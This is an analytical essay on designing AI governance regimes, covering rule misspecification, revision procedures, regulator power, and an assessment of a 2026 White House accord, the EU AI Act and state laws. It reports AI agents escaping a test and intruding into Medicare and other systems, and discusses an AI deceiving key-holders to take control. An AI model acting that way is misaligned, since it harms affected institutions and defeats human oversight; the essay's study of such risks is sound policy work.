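They maintain that the incidents support their larger view, because the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. They conclude that companies have time to improve. This is a reasonable reading of the known incidents, but people would not know about an agent that hid its traces well. Even the known agents were not always easy to catch, as the Medicare intrusion showed.

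Gruetzemacher separates losses of control from which recovery would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. No response plan helps when recovery is impossible, so the only useful work is to make such losses less likely or to make recovery possible. Engineers could do some of this by relying on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not overcome. They could build autonomous machines that reject any command without a person's cryptographic signature, and give power stations shutdown switches that work only by hand. An AI system trying to take control would then have to persuade or deceive whoever held the key, which would give people a better chance of noticing the attempt. Operators would need training for such attempts, and no operator should be able to act alone.

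## Revising the rules and limiting the regulator's power

Laws can fail, just as safeguards can. Suppose the first AI statute depends on ten judgements, such as which models to cover and how often to test them, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The legislature should therefore expect that at least one judgement is wrong, but it won't know which.

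A regime must therefore be able to find and correct its own errors, because otherwise an early mistake will last as long as the law does. It must also keep the powers it grants from becoming dangerous. The legislature may have given them to the wrong people, and officials can use them against anyone who would point out the error.

### How rules miss their purpose

Lawmakers can rarely write exactly what they want into a rule, so they use a proxy, something easier to observe that usually accompanies what they want. A speed limit, for example, uses speed as a proxy for safe driving. In an earlier article, *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock call a rule misspecified when it relies on a proxy that does not serve the rule's purpose.

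Some misspecified rules cover too little. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a system that would send missiles along an orbital path and bring them down before they completed a circuit, so they were never legally in orbit. Others cover too much. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but its definition of a driverless car included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

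A threshold can fail because its number becomes outdated or because the thing it measures stops mattering, and American export controls on computers failed in both ways. In 1991 the government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Foreign computers improved so quickly that officials raised the threshold six times by the end of 2000, to 85,000 million, doubling it about once a year. By then, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold could have kept that much computing power from them. The government still used the measure until 2006.

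Limits on the computing power used to train AI models could go the same way. They already miss capable models that need little computing power, and as chips become cheaper they will also catch more harmless projects.

### California's $100 million threshold

Winter and Bullock's main AI example is the $100 million threshold in SB 1047, a vetoed California bill. They say DeepSeek's cheap training run made the threshold more or less obsolete. Many people doubted that the run had cost less than $6 million, so that figure is worth checking.

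DeepSeek reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), using about 180,000 hours of chip time per trillion. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates that this comes to 2.66 million hours, or about $5.3 million at $2 an hour. Epoch considers the reported figures, if anything, high for a model of this kind. But they cover only the final run, and S&P Global points out that they leave out staff, research and experiments. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate, although DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, an investment firm that uses them for trading.

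These figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. SB 1047 counted the cost of training at market prices for computing, so the smaller figure applies, and Winter and Bullock are right that the bill would not have covered the model.

However, a lower cost threshold alone would not have covered DeepSeek's model, because a model also had to use more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Winston & Strawn's *Navigating California's SB 1047*. Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek is about 3 × 10²⁴, roughly a thirtieth of that. California would have had to lower both thresholds drastically, which would have covered many of the smaller companies the law was meant to spare. "Obsolete" is also a little strong, since the law would still cover the most expensive models even if a rival built a cheap one.

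A gap in another rule let DeepSeek get the chips it used for this model. In October 2022 the American government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia altered its best chips to comply and sold the new versions there, including the H800s that DeepSeek used. The Commerce Department closed the gap a year later with a rule that took effect within a week of its announcement. This was very fast for a regulator, but Chinese companies had already had a year to buy the chips.

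### Definitions that are hard to change, and one that covers everything

The EU made many parts of its AI Act adjustable. Under *Recital 173*, the European Commission can amend the list of high-risk systems by delegated act, a quicker form of legislation that Parliament or the member states can block. Article 51 also lets the Commission change the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) mistakenly objected that the Act had no provision for updating this threshold.

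The Commission cannot change the Act's basic categories so easily. One example, from Winter and Bullock, is that the Act regulates general-purpose models rather than the companies that make them. When someone modifies an existing model, it is often unclear whether the result counts as a new model, with all the duties that brings. The Commission can adjust the threshold for a model, but only new legislation can make the law apply to companies instead.

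The United States has the opposite problem, a definition that is too broad. President Trump's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), signed on September 29, told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term using an existing statute's definition of artificial intelligence. That statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, which probably includes spam filters.

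Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order changes terminology but not existing legal duties. But later laws could borrow the term. Safety campaigners use "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities, so a ban meant to cover only those systems would be absurdly broad under the order's usage. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition. That definition is supposed to reflect abilities such as amplifying human ingenuity, which would be very hard for a court to measure.

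### Ways to revise a rule

The value of a revision depends on how quickly someone notices the error and how quickly someone can correct it. Suppose a rule works for *T* months before it becomes outdated, then officials take *d* months to notice and *c* months to change it. If this keeps happening, the rule is wrong for a share of the time equal to

(*d* + *c*)/(*T* + *d* + *c*).

The table uses invented figures. The rule works for 12 months. The legislature needs 18 months to change it, and an agency needs 3. On average, officials notice an error halfway between reviews.

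| Who changes the rule | Yearly review | Review every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Wrong 67% of the time | Wrong 62% of the time |
| Agency | Wrong 43% of the time | Wrong 27% of the time |

Frequent reviews help much less if nobody can act on them quickly, which is a problem in California. SB 53, the transparency law that followed SB 1047, originally let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Starting in 2027, the state's technology department will instead recommend changes each year, and the legislature will decide whether to make them.

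Delegating definitions to an agency is the quickest of the usual methods, but it can still be slow. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and then wait 30 days after publishing the final version. They can skip some of these steps for good cause, but doing so risks a loss in court and takes away the public's chance to object. Winter and Bullock accept this trade-off within limits, and would have elected officials supervise the agency and restrict what it may change.

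*The Governance Misspecification Problem* concedes that scheduled reviews often turn into paperwork. An agency that checks only whether companies obeyed a rule will learn little about whether the rule works. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that oversight systems should be able to detect when their own measures are failing. To check a computing threshold, officials could test a sample of the models below it. If several had dangerous abilities, either the threshold would be too high or computing power would be the wrong thing to measure.

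An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule, but it also makes the rule easier to end, because opponents only have to block its renewal rather than win a vote to repeal it. Expiry therefore suits exceptional powers better than basic duties such as reporting incidents. If the reporting rules lapsed, legislators would lose their best source of evidence about the rest of the regime.

A rule can also state in advance what evidence will tighten or loosen it. For example, a regulator might require yearly inspections, reduce them to one every two years after three clean results, and double their frequency after a serious breach. Similarly, the European Commission proposed in 2025 that the start of the AI Act's high-risk rules depend on the availability of technical standards, according to the Council of the EU. The law as passed sets dates instead. The National Law Review's *EU Digital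 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that most of these duties now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

Revision also creates work for those who had already prepared to follow the first version. Mondaq's *Recent Amendments to the EU AI Act* notes that companies which prepared for the original timetable are now uncertain about what regulators will expect. Reuel and Undheim suggest regular review dates, published reasons and transition periods in which a company can follow either the old rules or the new ones. These would help with most revisions, but a transition period makes no sense when officials have just discovered that the old rule allows something dangerous.

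*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) rejects the assumption behind much of this, that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking. General laws often last longer than specific ones. For example, California's lawsuit against OpenAI did not require anyone to update a definition first. But lawsuits mostly come after the harm, so they cannot replace rules for irreversible steps.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that legislatures should put more effort into the institutions that produce rules. One of her examples is a regulatory market, in which private regulators licensed by the government compete to supervise companies. These regulators could revise their methods faster than an agency, and one regulator's mistake would not bind the whole industry. But companies might choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would still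 need experts who could recognise a bad regulator and take away its licence.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty that improved through revision. Governments signed it before scientists had confirmed that industrial chemicals called CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica. They promised only to halve their use of the main CFCs over about a decade, which would not have been enough.

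The treaty also required expert panels to reassess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. In 1990 governments agreed to end the use of these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for richer countries to 1996. They could act quickly because the treaty lets them tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus, and the change binds everyone about six months later. Adding a new chemical, by contrast, requires an amendment that each country must ratify.

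The Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs encouraged manufacturers to switch to HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. To correct this mistake, governments agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs too. Two years later, scientists who sample the air found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. They didn't have to rely on government reports because anyone could measure the gas in the atmosphere.

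Designers of an AI regime could copy the Montreal Protocol's standing panels and its separate procedures for changing numbers and changing scope, but the comparison fails in other ways. Air sampling can reveal undeclared CFC emissions but not an undeclared AI model. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs and could develop substitutes, whereas AI developers have no harmless substitute for a more capable model. No government expected CFCs to give it a decisive military lead, as one might expect of AI. The ozone layer slowly recovers once emissions stop, but published model weights remain available.

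Speed may be the greatest difference. Governments took 33 months to tighten the first limits. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 130-fold in 33 months. A treaty that began with modest limits on AI would need a much faster way to change them.

The Montreal Protocol is also a success chosen as an example in hindsight. A good procedure for revising rules helps only if governments are willing to use it. The climate treaties also have scientific assessments and regular meetings, yet global emissions kept rising for decades.

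### Powers that outlast their reason

A government that can monitor and stop any large AI project can also stop its critics' projects. If it licenses only a few developers, those companies may gain power over everyone who depends on their models. These dangers can arise even if no one starts with bad intentions, because each step can look like a reasonable safety measure.

Winter and Bullock cite the dispute between Anthropic and the American Department of War. In their view, the government appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for lawful positions it took in a contract negotiation. But they admit that the same measures, such as barring a company from defence supply chains or forcing it to change a model, might be what a government needs in a real emergency. This makes it hard to write a law that allows these measures in an emergency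 without also allowing the government to use them as punishment.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom concedes a risk in his own proposal for stronger global governance. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end, because the rulers might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better system. Countries that regulate AI differently can also learn from each other's mistakes, while a single authority with a mistaken theory has no other regulator's results to compare with its own. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which would have created a milder version of this problem. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

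The American phone records programme shows how surveillance can continue after its justification has gone. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave investigators wider access to business records until the end of 2005, then repeatedly renewed the power. The National Security Agency used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with approval from a secret court about every 90 days. The public learned of this from a leak in 2013. A federal oversight board then found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme in 2015.

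The programme had an expiry date, court review and congressional oversight, yet it continued for years. The judges heard only the government's side, and few of the people who might have challenged the programme knew it existed. An AI regime could have the same weakness, because much of its evidence has to stay confidential.

Rost uses a test from the philosopher Philip Pettit, that nobody should have an uncontrolled ability to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. A power passes only if the people it affects can challenge, review and override its use. In the six cases Rost rated, this condition and public justification came under strain more consistently than the ability to correct an AI system. This pattern is plausible, because a government can give itself the power to correct AI systems by hiring engineers and passing a law, but it has less reason to give outsiders power over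 itself.

### Do the safeguards slow emergency action?

A narrow mandate is the safeguard least likely to cause delay, because it restricts officials' powers but adds no step before they act. Inspectors could be allowed to count chips and read test results but not customers' conversations. An emergency order could stop a training run but not force a company to change a model's political opinions. But like any rule based on a prediction, a narrow mandate may not cover the next danger.

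Courts can review an emergency order after it takes effect, so review need not delay it. American intelligence law lets the attorney general authorise an urgent wiretap at once but requires an application to a court within seven days. An AI law could let an official halt a training run immediately, and the halt would expire after a week unless a judge confirmed it. To avoid the mistake of the phone records programme, the judge should hear from the company and from an independent lawyer with access to the secret evidence. If the harm would be irreversible, the halt should continue beyond a week while the judge is still deciding, up to a firm time limit.

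Dividing authority can slow a decision, although it can also improve it. Suppose each of three officials has an independent 90% chance of supporting a justified halt and a 10% chance of supporting an abusive one:

| Who must agree | Justified halts approved | Abusive halts approved |
|---|---|---|
| One official alone | 90% | 10% |
| Two of the three | 97% | 3% |
| All three | 73% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three officials to agree on a halt prevents more abuse than relying on a single official and blocks fewer justified halts. The officials could decide in a few minutes by telephone. Requiring all three to agree prevents almost all abuse but blocks more than a quarter of justified halts. These results depend on the officials judging independently. If a president appoints all three and can dismiss them, they may behave like one official.

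Slower approval makes more sense for the government's own use of AI. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes prohibiting certain government uses until Congress passes a law approving the particular deployment. Congress would act far too slowly to stop a runaway system, but here the delay protects people from a government that wants to use AI against them. Winter and Bullock also suggest that governments use only AI systems that have shown they will refuse illegal orders. This would replace some of the protection lost when an AI does work that a human official might have refused.

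Publishing reasons need not delay an order, since officials can do it after the order takes effect. They may have to withhold details that would help attackers, but they can still tell the public which power they used, against whom and when the order ends. The law could also require them to publish the withheld details after a fixed period unless a court agreed to keep them secret.

### Bending to evidence or to lobbying

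If officials can easily change a rule when they learn something new, they can also easily change it when a company complains. Besides replacing the attorney general's power, the amendments that narrowed SB 53 dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Some of these changes may have been sensible, but the committee explains them as a response to opponents' concerns rather than to new evidence about the risk.

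The EU's delay is harder to classify. Its legislators explained in a text published by the Council of the EU that technical standards were late and compliance was more burdensome than expected. Both are legitimate reasons to revise a timetable, but companies that simply wanted more time would give the same reasons. Nobody can tell from the delay alone whether these problems or the companies' wish for more time mattered more.

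Frequent reviews correct errors sooner, but they also give lobbyists more chances to push the rules in their favour. Suppose each review raises or lowers a threshold by 10%, and the evidence favours neither direction, but pressure from companies makes a rise 60% likely. The threshold would then rise by an average of 2% per review. After five years, it would be about 10% higher with yearly reviews and about 49% higher with quarterly reviews.

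Companies can influence a rule without asking for a weaker one. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that AI risk management is drifting toward technical practices that suit large technology companies and the experts they employ but don't reduce harm enough. A regulator that learns about AI mainly from developers may come to share their view of which risks matter. Reuel and Undheim would set up standing committees within government to consult academics and civil society as well as industry. This should widen the range of advice, although companies, unlike most other groups, can afford to attend every meeting.

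A better safeguard is to state in advance what evidence would change a rule in either direction, and to have people with no financial interest in the outcome assess that evidence. A company asking to raise a threshold would then have to show, for example, that models just above it had repeatedly displayed no dangerous abilities. Officials should publish the request, the evidence and their reasons. They could still make a bad decision, but outsiders could challenge the specific evidence and reasons behind it.

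A legislature could also make it harder to loosen a rule than to tighten it. This would protect rules from lobbying, but it would preserve excessive caution of the kind that Winter and Bullock see in nuclear regulation. The extra protection is easiest to justify for rules about the few steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights.

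## Testing a whole regime against the requirements

A government could have a monitoring office, a list of triggers and the legal power to halt training, and still fail in an emergency because the monitoring office never tells the people who can order the halt. Anyone judging a regime should therefore check each requirement separately, then work through a hypothetical emergency from start to finish to see where the response would fail.

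### Four questions for each requirement

The reviewer asks the same four questions about monitoring, triggers, the power to stop, international coordination, preparation for failure and revision:

1. Who has the duty? The answer should be a named office or post, because a duty that belongs to "the industry" belongs to nobody.
2. What evidence would show that they are meeting it? A published policy shows only that someone wrote a policy.
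3. How long does it take from event to action?
4. What happens if they ignore it?

A requirement is met if the regime has a definite answer to all four questions. It is partly met if someone has taken on the task but at least one answer is missing or weak, and unmet if nobody has taken it on.

*AI Governance at the Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines five American proposals, and two of its questions are worth adding here. The first is whether the people given a task are able to do it. A new office with no engineers, for example, can't do technical work. The second is whether the proposed tools would achieve their purpose even if everyone used them properly. Nobody can fully answer the second question for transformative AI, but a reviewer can at least ask whether a tool would have helped in a past incident.

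Secrecy makes the question about evidence harder to answer. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a review in which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The White House later said it would keep the framework secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts such reviews as reasonable but wants published thresholds, time limits, understandable outcomes and someone to hold accountable. She points out that export controls have long combined published thresholds for review with classified assessment methods. So a reviewer should not accept secrecy about methods as a reason for secrecy about who is covered.

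### When the parts do not connect

A regime stops a danger only if every necessary step succeeds, so an average score for its parts can be misleading. Suppose a regime has a 90% chance of noticing a danger, a 90% chance of reporting it to the right office and a 90% chance that the office decides correctly, but nobody has the power to carry out the decision. The average of the four chances is 67.5%, but the chance of stopping the danger is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0 = 0. A trigger that nobody monitors should therefore count as absent, and so should a warning that reaches nobody with authority.

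*The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) uses press reports to document several broken connections in OpenAI's 2026 record. Months before the Hugging Face intrusion, employees warned managers that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The warning reached people with authority, but nothing obliged them to act on it. When OpenAI finally told Australia about the Medicare intrusion, it wrote to a public mailbox. Its agents also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI did not notice these intrusions, which were found by researchers at Transluce who had no duty to look.

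### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describe its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
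2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

This is a sensible arrangement inside a company. It covers training as well as release, so it would apply to a test like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped. It also gives engineers and auditors a way to get their findings to the board, which could overrule a manager worried about a launch date.

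Outside the company, the accord does badly on the four questions. The duty falls on each company, but the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A critic quoted in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* notes that it also leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. An outsider could check that a company had hired an auditor but could hardly show that its controls were not robust. None of the four layers has a deadline. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the audit reports, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) finds no stated consequences for a company that ignores the agreement. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "consequences" but did not say what they would be.

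Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A careful company and a careless one could therefore both truthfully claim to comply.

### A test from foreign-investment review

Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), applied a stricter test in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published two days after the signing. CFIUS reviews foreign investments for threats to national security and can require a company to agree to conditions. By law, such an agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

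He starts with the wording, in which the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. He says any government lawyer would strike both words because nobody could prove a breach. Mascellino reports that the companies committed to the measures whether or not they become law, but this wording makes it hard to show that a company has broken its commitment. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly and set standards. Martin thinks Trump's signature could be taken as a signal that competition authorities would tolerate such meetings, though this is unclear. If so, the accord might make it easier for the companies to coordinate, which they had wanted to do.

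The layers might be effective if companies followed them. Outsiders could verify that a board committee exists, but only the company would know what the committee had learned. Monitoring would depend on an auditor who reports to the company, and nobody could enforce anything. Martin concludes that the accord has promising ideas but leaves the work of meeting the CFIUS test to others.

The comparison is slightly unfair. Foreign investors accept CFIUS's conditions because the government could otherwise block their deals, but the White House had no such leverage at that lunch, since AI companies don't need its approval to train a model. This suggests that a stronger accord would require the government to be able to withhold something the companies want.

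Martin's larger point is that companies will slow down only if safety failures become more expensive for them than falling behind, and small fines would not achieve this. He cites a leaked filing in which Anthropic reported $4.6 billion in revenue for 2025. At that rate, the maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation of California's transparency law equals about two hours of revenue.

### Can a pledge become a law?

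The best defence of the accord is that companies can adopt voluntary standards at once, discover which ones work, and give legislators tested rules to copy. The accord's text leaves room for this step: "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves other questions unanswered.

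The transparency laws in California and New York give this defence some support, because they mostly require what the largest developers were already doing. The federal record is less encouraging. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) compares the accord to the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained in 2023 from many of the same companies. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those commitments, says Biden's staff knew that pledges would not be enough, so Biden followed them with binding rules in an executive order. Trump then revoked the order.

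The accord also doesn't specify what would trigger its replacement. It could have committed the companies, for instance, to supporting a mandatory audit law if one of them failed an audit or if a model caused another intrusion. The phrase "may make sense" commits no one to anything, and a company that wanted to delay a law could always ask for more time to try the voluntary version. Waiting also does nothing about a developer that never signed, because a voluntary regime cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound", as an article in Just Security about the June order observes.

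Congress could now act without waiting for the companies, but an AI bill would need Republican votes. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the midterm elections gave Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would need 4 Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans to override a veto. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports to Congress, might win that many votes.

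Both public and private work has followed so far. OpenAI's embedded evaluators, and the board committee that will receive some of their findings, resemble the accord's last two layers. Sanger says the accord included a promise to embed outside experts, but its layers call only for an auditor or evaluator, and Amodei and Altman had made that promise separately.

Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, who is responsible for developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. The force could help meet the requirement to prepare for failure, which the accord neglects. But its remit only establishes who has the duty. The force should count toward that requirement once it can show a plan, the staff to carry it out and an exercise in which they tried it. Responding to threats is also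 a different job from receiving audit reports, so the force does not by itself connect the accord's auditors to the government.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a private Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Görgen expects by early 2027. Its jobs would include defining how companies report incidents. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a related proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA can discipline its members because federal law makes most brokers join and a public agency supervises FINRA. An AI body that companies could leave at will would be private like FINRA but would lack the legal backing that lets FINRA discipline its members.

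### The accord, the EU and the states compared

The table applies the four questions to the accord, the EU's AI Act and the state laws, mainly those of California and New York.

| Requirement | White House accord | EU rules | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Partly: auditors look inside, but report only to the company | Partly: officials can demand documents and test models, but the duty to report incidents is uncertain | Partly: developers must report incidents, but mostly assess themselves |
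| Triggers | Unmet: no stated condition obliges anyone to act | Partly: a computing threshold brings duties, but developers set most risk levels | Partly: an incident starts a reporting deadline, but developers choose what would stop a model |
| Power to stop | Unmet: no outsider can halt anything | Partly: officials can have a model withdrawn, but only from the EU market | Unmet: officials can seek penalties but cannot order a halt themselves |
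| International coordination | Unmet: it includes only American companies and their government | Partly: 27 countries share the rules, but most frontier developers are elsewhere | Unmet: developers have no duty to warn foreign governments |
| Preparation for failure | Unmet: companies repair their own controls, and nobody plans for the victims | Partly: developers report serious incidents and possible corrections, but victims get no response plan | Partly: California's emergency office receives reports, but the law provides no joint response |
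| Revision | Partly: companies will meet to set standards, but nobody else has a say | Partly: officials can change thresholds but not the basic categories | Partly: California reviews its definitions yearly, but only legislators can change them |

None of the 18 entries is rated "met", and some of the "partial" ratings are generous. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Medicare intrusion. One reason may be that the law leaves it unclear which incidents a company must report. The EU requires companies to report certain incidents and has an office to receive the reports, but the office may not receive all of them.

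Some entries should improve. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's summary of state and federal requirements. Representative Ro Khanna wants auditors to report to a federal agency, The News International reports. That change would connect the accord's third layer to someone outside the company, although the agency would still need the power to act.

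OpenAI is subject to all three arrangements at once, and together they cover some of each other's gaps. A state reporting deadline, for example, partly makes up for the accord's lack of one. But if a dangerous model runs only inside an American company, the EU cannot usefully withdraw it, the states cannot order it stopped, and the accord gives nobody outside the company a say. The federal government might improvise, as it did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that officials lifted that restriction within weeks through informal negotiations, which makes it hard to know what would justify the next one.

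### Rehearsing a failure

A table like this relies on what the rules provide on paper. A scenario test works through an imagined incident hour by hour to find what each person would know, decide and be able to do. In a tabletop exercise, people from the organisations concerned play their own roles, or someone else's, while a facilitator tells them what happens.

Suppose an internal model at one of the accord's signatories breaks into a Canadian hospital's computers on a Friday night. If the company's monitor works, staff see an alert and can stop the run, but the accord doesn't require them to call the hospital. The outside auditor may learn of the incident at the next review, and the board committee at its next meeting. By then the hospital may have spent the weekend wondering whether a foreign government had attacked it. The facilitator should then repeat the scenario with the monitor switched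 off. This time the hospital has to discover the attack itself, and it has no way of knowing which company to call.

A useful exercise gives players only the information they would really have, and requires anyone who orders a shutdown to name the law that allows it. It also times each step and includes someone who would lose money from a delay. If every player already agrees that the danger is serious, the exercise leaves out the hardest part of the decision.

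In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led an exercise in which more than 50 specialists from government and industry worked through a simulated security incident involving an AI system. After a second exercise that September, the agency published a guide in January 2025 to help companies and officials share information about such incidents. Because the sharing is voluntary, the exercises improved coordination between people who already wanted to cooperate, but did not test what happens when a company withholds information.

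*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers a longer period. It reports on Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants act for governments and technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. The facilitators drew on 43 games played over four years. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them. Races between the players were destabilising, cybersecurity mattered a great deal and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

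Treaty designers should take these patterns seriously, but they aren't estimates of what governments will do. The rules of the games determine how fast AI improves and what happens when a player cheats, and the evidence comes from the people who ran the games. If agreements collapsed in half the games, it would not follow that half of all AI treaties will collapse. Exercises are better at exposing gaps in a plan, and one game can be enough to show, for example, that the plan doesn't specify whom to call.

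### What expert surveys can add

Another way to judge a regime is to ask experts whether its measures would work. In the best-known survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk and colleagues, 2024), 76 experts in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure and biological weapons judged 27 measures. Three stood out: reporting incidents and sharing security information, outside audits of models before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. More than 60% of the experts agreed that each would be effective in all four risk areas studied.

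An earlier survey, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett and colleagues, 2023), found even more support. Of 51 respondents from AI companies, universities and civil society, 98% at least somewhat agreed that leading laboratories should carry out risk assessments before deployment and have outsiders audit their models. Romanosky and colleagues' 2026 survey of 24 experts was smaller than either.

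This agreement helps a government decide what to try first, but it is weak evidence that a measure works. Experts read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* experts have an average correlation of *ρ*, their combined opinion is only as informative as that of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent experts. With 76 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this is about 3. A thousand more experts with the same correlation would barely raise the number.

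The formula also assumes that errors cancel out on average, which they won't if everybody shares a false belief. The surveys' emphasis on checks before deployment may reflect such a belief. The worst known incidents of 2026 happened during testing, possibly weeks before a model's last check before release. An expert in 2024 could have had good reasons to recommend those checks, but they might not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion.

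Respondents may also agree because a measure is vague. "Outside audits" could mean six METR staff with access like an employee's, or a consultant who reads the company's own policy. To answer the four questions, respondents have to say which version they support, and their answers can show that they never agreed on the measure.

### Complete proposals

Craig Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that developers can be held to constraints on how they build and deploy frontier AI, in ways that outsiders can verify, report and audit. If they are right, this answers a common excuse for vague pledges like the accord, which is that nobody could check anything more precise.

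Those three properties mainly concern evidence, which is only one of the four questions, so a constraint can have all three and still fail. An auditor might prove that a company has been training a model without the promised isolation, but report it to an office that cannot stop the training. To pass the whole test, the regime must also give someone a duty to act on the report, set a deadline for acting, and hold both the developer and the responsible official accountable for ignoring it. It must meet the other requirements as well, since even perfect audits of American companies would not cover a Chinese one or help a hospital recover.

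*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, spells out how its measures depend on one another. Government agencies would set hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities, and specify the safeguards for each level. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. The framework acknowledges that the examiners would have nothing to enforce without the standards. Stating these dependencies makes the framework easier to test than a list of separate reforms, but the dependencies also mean that one delay can delay the rest. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels. In that time, at AISI's estimated rate, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow to about 2.4 times what it was at the start.

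*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), addresses part of this problem by stating what goes wrong if any component is missing. Under the proposal, developers would report to the federal government every quarter on how far they had automated AI research and how well people were overseeing it, and would report any material change within four business days. ARI singles out automated research because it is the ability most likely to make progress outrun a fixed schedule for reviewing standards. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also calls for those standards to be mandatory and enforceable.

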